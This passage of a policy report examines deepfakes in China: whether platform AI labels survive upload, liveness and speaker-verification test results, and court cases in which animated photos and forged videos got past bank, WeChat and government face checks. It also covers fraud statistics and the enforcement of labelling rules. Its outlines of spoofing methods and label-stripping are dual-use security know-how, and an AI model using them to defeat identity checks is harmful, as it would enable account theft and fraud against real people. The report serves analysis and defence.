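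Labels may have a weaker effect on persuasion because readers can judge a policy argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, while a photograph of a flood is evidence only if the flood happened. If so, labels should be most useful on realistic images and video, where China's rules require them to be prominent.

### Whether labels survive an upload

People can only react to labels they see. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) uploaded 17 images and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled the largest share (14 of 17) and X the smallest (7 of 17).

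The test included Kling AI, a Chinese generator. Its files contained metadata and a visible watermark, but the platforms labelled only one of seven uploads. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts, where the platforms allowed it, and looked for the original signs. The platforms had stripped most of them, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, which include hidden watermarks. China's mandatory standard requires an implicit label in the metadata but leaves watermarks optional, so the required label seems to be the kind more easily lost in ordinary copying.

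The test didn't separate the effects of compression from those of removing metadata, and it didn't follow files through repeated reposting. It also didn't include any platforms from mainland China, where the labelling measures require platforms to add a record of their own role to the metadata. Platforms there might preserve labels better. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, was the only one of the four platforms tested that consistently added its own AI label to downloaded files.

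Chinese journalists have run smaller tests on Chinese platforms. 尹 (2026), in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, reported that platforms flagged untouched AI images within ten minutes but did not flag deliberately altered copies. In June 2026, China Central Television tried to post videos on 12 platforms and found that all except JD.com and Baidu's publishing service made the uploader choose a content label first, as the CAC requires. This requirement helps people who would otherwise forget to declare AI content, but someone who wants to deceive can still choose a false label.

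When only some AI content is labelled, viewers may assume that the rest is real, which could make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that was unlabelled, and others in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-generated material.

Viewers can reasonably trust unlabelled posts somewhat more, but a missing label lowers the odds that a post is synthetic by much less than they might think. Suppose half of all posts are AI-made, and a platform labels 61% of those and no genuine ones. AI-made posts would then make up 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.5), or about 28%, of the unlabelled posts. A missing label is even weaker evidence for the posts that matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts, mostly on subjects such as war and elections, and only 33% of the realistic deepfakes they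 found had a platform label.

### How testers measure a face or voice check

The type of attack affects what a test of an authentication system needs to include. Testers can study presentation attacks by showing a liveness detector masks, photographs and screens. Injection attacks bypass the sensor, so the result depends on the phone, the app and the connection as well as the detector. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) therefore treats injection as a separate problem and tries to identify video that comes from software rather than a physical camera.

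Testers report two main kinds of error:

*False acceptance rate = impostor attempts accepted / all impostor attempts*

*False rejection rate = genuine attempts rejected / all genuine attempts*

Raising the threshold *τ* lowers the first rate and raises the second, so researchers often compare systems by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Few operators would choose that threshold, since a bank may prefer to inconvenience more customers to keep out more thieves.

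An ordinary false acceptance rate usually measures how often a system accepts impostors who present their own face or voice. It doesn't predict how the system will handle a good copy of the account holder's face or voice.

### Liveness tests on faces

The most realistic recent face test comes from the United States. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial liveness detectors on 634 paid volunteers, who photographed themselves on three models of phone in September 2024. The detectors were passive, meaning they examined a picture without asking the user to move. The vendors had set the detectors to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the testers considered a rate below 3% acceptable.

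| Conditions | Average share of genuine users rejected | Median | Detectors below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. One detector rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. A bank that tested this detector only in its own offices would miss the problem.

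The test measured how detectors treat honest users, not how many attacks they would stop. But if customers complain that they cannot log in at night, the operator may make the detector less strict, which would let more fakes through.

Detectors also have trouble with forgeries unlike those they learned from. In *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), models trained on one collection of real and fake faces and tested on others had average accuracies of about 48% to 57%. That is close to guessing if a collection has as many real faces as fake ones. Commercial detectors trained on more varied data could do better than these research models.

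### Speaker verification against cloned voices

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for China. The team, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three kinds of software. They then tested the clones on a speaker verification model set to accept one ordinary impostor in 10,000 (a false acceptance rate of 0.01%). The model accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the software.

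The clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, close to or within the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two recordings of the same person. Hong and colleagues describe their findings as applying to commercial systems, but they trained the model themselves, using a research design. Their results are a good reason to test banks' own systems, which might do better or worse.

A separate detector for synthetic speech can help. The best one that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones made with the same software as its training examples. On speech from eight newer systems, the rate rose to 24.84%, so a detector set to make both kinds of error equally often would accept about a quarter of the fakes and reject about a quarter of the genuine speakers. The second test used only 326 recordings, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

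Background noise caused a similar problem, raising the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%. Adding noise to the training recordings reduced this to 2.55%. Noise is easier to prepare for than a new cloning method, because developers know in advance what a noisy street sounds like.

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) tested systems that combine speaker verification with spoof detection and found the same unevenness. Error rates were about 1% to 3% for several types of cloned voice but 22% to 24% for one. An average across all types would understate the risk, because an attacker who finds that type can keep using it.

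The Beijing fintech alliance's voluntary standard for face checks makes testing against new attack methods optional. These results suggest that regulators should prioritize making such testing compulsory for both face and voice checks.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that does well in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms in use, because genuine users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a bank carries out 1,000,000 face checks, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

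*95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%*

or fewer than one in 100. To make even half of the alarms real, the bank would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.01%. None of the three averages in Howard and colleagues' test came close to that. At their office-light average of 4%, the bank would raise nearly 40,000 false alarms.

If the bank refused everyone the detector flagged, it would lock out 9,999 customers to stop 95 attackers. Asking flagged users for a second factor would work better, because most customers could provide one and someone with only a forged face could not. If 2% of the flagged customers failed this step, about 200 would lose access. The bank would still miss the five attacks the detector didn't flag, so it might require the second factor from everyone for large payments. A second factor protects better against attackers who fool the authentication system than against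 those who fool the customer, since a fraudster may persuade a customer to hand over a code or approve the payment.

The calculation depends heavily on the number of attacks. With 10,000 attacks instead of 100, the same detector would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. Laboratory tests cannot measure the number of real-world attacks, because researchers choose how many fakes to include. The real number depends on how often attackers decide to try and which systems they target.

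Tests of single components also do not show how well a complete commercial system works. A bank may combine face matching and liveness detection with checks on the device and on unusual payments. If the worst cloning result from Hong and colleagues' first test (83%) and the error rate on unfamiliar speech from their second (25%) applied to the same attacks, and the two defences failed independently, about 21% of clones would pass both. But the failures may well be linked, because a more faithful clone could get past both. Howard and colleagues note that operational tests, which study a system in use, capture more of these conditions than tests on a fixed set of images, but are more expensive and harder to repeat.

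## What court cases, fraud reports and enforcement records show

Chinese police and courts have dealt with forged faces since at least 2021, three years before TC260 published clause 3.2.1(b). In the best-documented cases, a machine accepted a synthetic face as real. Frauds against people are harder to document because video calls usually leave no file.

### Face checks that failed

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district charged a group with issuing false invoices for more than 500 million yuan. To register each of its shell companies on a government platform, the group had to pass a face check as the person named on the application. Lan Tianming (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业*, reported that members passed the check by animating portraits they had bought for 30 yuan each. They also got past the face check on a widely used business-licence app. The 500 million yuan is the total on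 the invoices and doesn't measure losses from the forged faces.

Three people in Rugao, Jiangsu province, were paid to make videos of WeChat users' faces for thieves who had taken over the users' accounts. The videos were meant to get past WeChat, which had blocked the accounts for suspected abuse and would unblock them only for the verified owner. The three earned between about 14,800 and 19,700 yuan each. In July 2022 the court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information, jailing one for 11 months and giving the other two suspended sentences. Modern Express's *照片做成动态人脸视频属于个人信息* (2026) covered the case in July 2026, when the case was added to a national database that guides judges in similar cases. The crimes took place in 2020 and early 2021, so the case is limited evidence about face checks in 2026.

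The sum stolen can be small even when the breach is serious. In Nanjing, a man named Fu used forged faces to enter the payment accounts of 23 people, according to CCTV's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025). He changed the password and phone number on five accounts and used one victim's bank card to buy two phones for 15,996 yuan in total. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to four and a half years for credit card fraud and infringing personal information.

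Fu had tried several payment platforms and succeeded on only one. The prosecutor Xu Jia said that this platform let users change their password after a face check alone, and that another layer of authentication would have stopped Fu. Prosecutors sent the platform a warning, and it fixed the weakness. The case is good evidence for requiring a second factor.

A gang in Changsha misled users and bypassed authentication in the same fraud. Its members posed as customer service staff or game streamers and persuaded people to install remote-control software, through which they obtained personal data. A student named Wu then supplied forged videos of the victims' faces that passed a bank payment platform's check, according to 央视网's *大学生用AI人脸伪造视频盗刷超5万元，被判刑* (2026). OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) reports that the gang stole more than 50,000 yuan and that Wu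 went to prison. The gang used no deepfake to deceive the victims themselves. A code sent to the victims' phones might not have stopped the theft, because the gang could already control those phones.

In Hangzhou, two people surnamed Hu entered nearly 30 shopping accounts to steal information and sold accounts they had verified with forged faces, according to CCTV热线12's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026). A court ordered them to apologise publicly and pay damages for harming the public interest. The AI Incident Database lists four arrests and earnings of 200,000 yuan in what appears to be the same case.

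A group in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, worked on a much larger scale. Police arrested 14 suspects and seized more than 50,000 synthetic face videos, according to Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026). The group had sold more than 80,000 accounts, which buyers used to advertise overseas gambling and pornography sites. Police put its illegal gains at just over 600,000 yuan, or about 7.50 yuan per account, but many accounts reportedly sold for 30 to 50 yuan. The police figure may be net of costs or cover only traceable money. By June 2026 the case had gone to prosecutors but not to trial.

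Shanghai police found a smaller business during routine online patrols in March 2026. Two men surnamed Wang had been passing face checks for customers, and the service sold for 90 to 100 yuan a time. One had verified about 230 accounts and made about 10,000 yuan, and the other had verified about 160 and made about 8,000 yuan, according to 上观新闻's *90元一次！“AI换脸”骗过人脸识别，两男子代证实名认证获刑* (2026). The police had accused them of illegally obtaining computer data. Prosecutors changed the charge to illegally controlling a computer system, because the men had made the platform reach a false decision rather than taken its data. The court agreed and gave them suspended sentences of ten and eight months, with small fines. The prosecutors told platforms to keep improving liveness detection and not to shift the risk onto ordinary users.

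The group in the 2021 invoice case charged between 25 and 300 yuan per job. The Shanghai price in 2026 suggests that some checks are still cheap to bypass, although a price doesn't show how many attempts fail.

### People who believed a face or voice

In a well-known early case from 2023, a fraudster in Baotou used face-swapping to impersonate someone on a video call and obtain a money transfer. IAPP, summarising a Reuters report, said such a case had caused alarm in China.

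In a Shandong case that CCTV热线12 reported in September 2026, a married mother short of money, named Sun, posed for six years as the wealthy online girlfriend of a man named Li. For video chats, she animated the face on a fake identity card. She also used synthetic audio to stage a conversation with a "brother", who said that the demolition of the family's factory would bring in 600,000 yuan. Li sent her more than 130,000 yuan in six months and discovered the deception only when a debt collector called him.

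Some accounts of deepfake fraud rest only on what the people involved believe happened. *普通人被AI诈骗的可能性* (法源观察, 2026) describes how Qiu Jie, while gaming, heard what sounded like a friend asking for 5,000 yuan over a voice channel. Qiu noticed that the friend was offline and didn't pay. In another case, someone impersonated a lawyer on video calls and almost persuaded a woman to put 50,000 US dollars into an investment app. AI may well have produced the voice and the face, but neither story mentions a forensic test, and the voice Qiu heard might have been a good mimic.

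The police's anti-fraud app now lets people check suspicious video, audio and pictures for signs of AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026), but a victim who didn't record the call has nothing to upload. Investigators have better evidence against people who sell forged faces. For example, Jiaozhou police seized the forged videos, and Shanghai prosecutors had an expert opinion on the software.

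### Civil claims over copied faces and voices

People have also sued in civil court over copies of their faces or voices. According to Beijing Review, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights, China's first such ruling on an AI-generated voice. Two months later the same court ruled against the operator of a face-swapping app that had turned other people's videos into templates. The operator was liable even though it had hired another company to do the swapping, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

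Such claims can succeed even if nobody was fooled, so they are weak evidence of how often deepfakes mislead people. They may also understate how often people's likenesses are misused. In *深度伪造商业应用软件的权利侵害及制度因应*, Sun Hui (2025) examined 41 judgments on deepfake apps and concluded that civil liability deters too little and that individuals have fewer resources for litigation than companies. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidelines may help, because a victim can seek an injunction where waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair.

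### What the fraud figures count

Commentators quote a Ministry of Public Security figure of more than 300 solved face-swapping frauds, involving over 500 million yuan. Meng Bo (2026), a Beijing lawyer, cites the figure from other media in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* and describes it as the total up to September 2026. 法源观察 adds that the largest case involved 20 million yuan. Neither source gives a starting date for the count or defines face-swapping fraud.

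The figure works out at about 1.7 million yuan per case, roughly 13 times what Li lost. Either large frauds are overrepresented in the count or a single "case" can include many victims. Three hundred cases would be about 0.12% of the 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases that police solved in 2025, a ministry total that appears in AIX财经's *我被AI诈骗盯上了* (2026). The share of all frauds that involve deepfakes may be different, because both figures leave out unsolved and unreported cases, and police may not record whether a caller's face was synthetic.

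Criminal charges don't show which cases involved deepfakes either. Meng explains that China has no separate offence for abusing deep synthesis, so courts apply existing ones. The defendants in Rugao, Nanjing and Shanghai all used forged faces to get past a check, but the courts convicted them of different combinations of crimes. Someone who searched only for fraud convictions would miss most of these cases.

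The prosecutors' regular statistics use these legal categories and have none for deepfakes. In the first half of 2026, prosecutors charged 32,000 people with telecom and online fraud and 2,641 with infringing personal information (刘, 2026, *全国检察机关上半年提起公诉60.3万人*). These figures count people charged, not cases or victims.

At a press conference in July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, named three main kinds of AI crime: using a forged identity to enter government and company systems, impersonating acquaintances or authority figures, and spreading rumours. Science and Technology Daily gives a count only for rumours, of more than 170 cases in six months. The prosecutors' series and the ministry's annual fraud total both combine deepfake fraud with other online fraud, so they can't show whether deepfake fraud is growing.

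### Enforcement of the labelling rules

In February 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered platforms including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat to remove accounts and posts over missing AI labels. This was the first major enforcement action it had disclosed under the labelling rules, according to *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026). The CAC also published a batch of typical cases on 12 February, according to Digital Policy Alert.

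OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers missing AI labels, and Yicai Global (2026) reports on a drive to standardise labels on short videos. On 30 April the CAC began a four-month campaign against disinformation, content that harms minors and other misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the results.

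| Reported in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items | Missing AI labels |
| Early May | Over 98,000 accounts | Missing AI labels |
| 12 May | Over 520,000 videos and 68,000 accounts | Short-video labelling, including content not made with AI |
| 1 September | Over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps | Many kinds of harmful AI content, including impersonation |

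Adding these totals could count the same account or post more than once. The 98,000 accounts may include the 13,000 from February, and the short-video drive ran over the same months. The two OECD totals come from AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, so they deserve less weight than totals from a CAC notice.

None of the totals measures how well platforms comply, because they don't show how many unlabelled posts there were overall. The 543,000 items would be more than half of all unlabelled posts if there were a million, but only about 0.5% if there were 100 million. The totals also don't separate harmless videos whose makers forgot the label from videos that cost somebody money. To estimate compliance, an auditor would need to upload known AI content or draw a random sample of posts. The small upload tests that Chinese journalists ran in 2026 are closer to such an audit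 than the CAC's totals are.

Regulators have also acted against services that generate the content. In April 2026 they punished three for labelling failures, with measures including inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problems, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). They also penalised the individuals responsible. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies the services as the video editor Jianying, the Cat Box app and the Jimeng AI website. Acting against services may achieve more than deleting posts, since correcting one popular generator can result in labels on everything its users make with it.

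The police carry out their own inspections of AI services. They made more than 600 in the first half of 2026 and took more than 30 enforcement actions, ranging from warnings to closures, according to Science and Technology Daily. The ministry gave no separate figures for labelling.

### Which cases come to light

Several of the sellers were discovered after advertising. The Rugao group used chat groups, Wu posted on several chat platforms, and Shanghai police found their case through online advertisements. A fraudster who forges faces only for their own use is harder to find. People whose stolen identities are used to open new accounts may never find out, and a company that quietly refunds a customer may have little reason to tell the police.

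Evidence can also disappear before police reach it. Xin and Wang write that suspects often change servers and use anonymous identities, and that electronic evidence is easy to encrypt, alter or destroy. In the Jiaozhou case, the software ran on servers abroad and buyers often paid in virtual currency.

Courts and prosecutors then choose which cases to publicise. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that "typical cases" in China serve to educate the public and guide lower courts. A court may therefore publicise a case because it settles a legal question, even if the crime is unusual.

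Researchers who rely on news reports face a similar problem. *公共安全视角下深度伪造风险的概念模型与生成机理* (Zhan Guobin and Chen Yifan, 2025) bases its model of deepfake risk on 12 widely reported cases. Only two were Chinese: a fake video of Xiaomi's chairman swearing and a scientist's face used to sell goods. None of the 12 involved an automatic face check, so a reader who knew only these cases would miss the half of clause 3.2.1(b) about bypassing authentication.

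Cloned voices did very well against a speaker verification model in Hong and colleagues' test, but the automatic checks that failed in these prosecutions were all face checks. Banks and platforms may rarely rely on voice alone, or criminals may find faces easier to obtain. Either would explain why an attack that often succeeds in a test is uncommon as a crime.

A crime can also be common even when there are few prosecutions. If the Jiaozhou suspects stand trial together, the courts will count one case, although the group sold more than 80,000 accounts.
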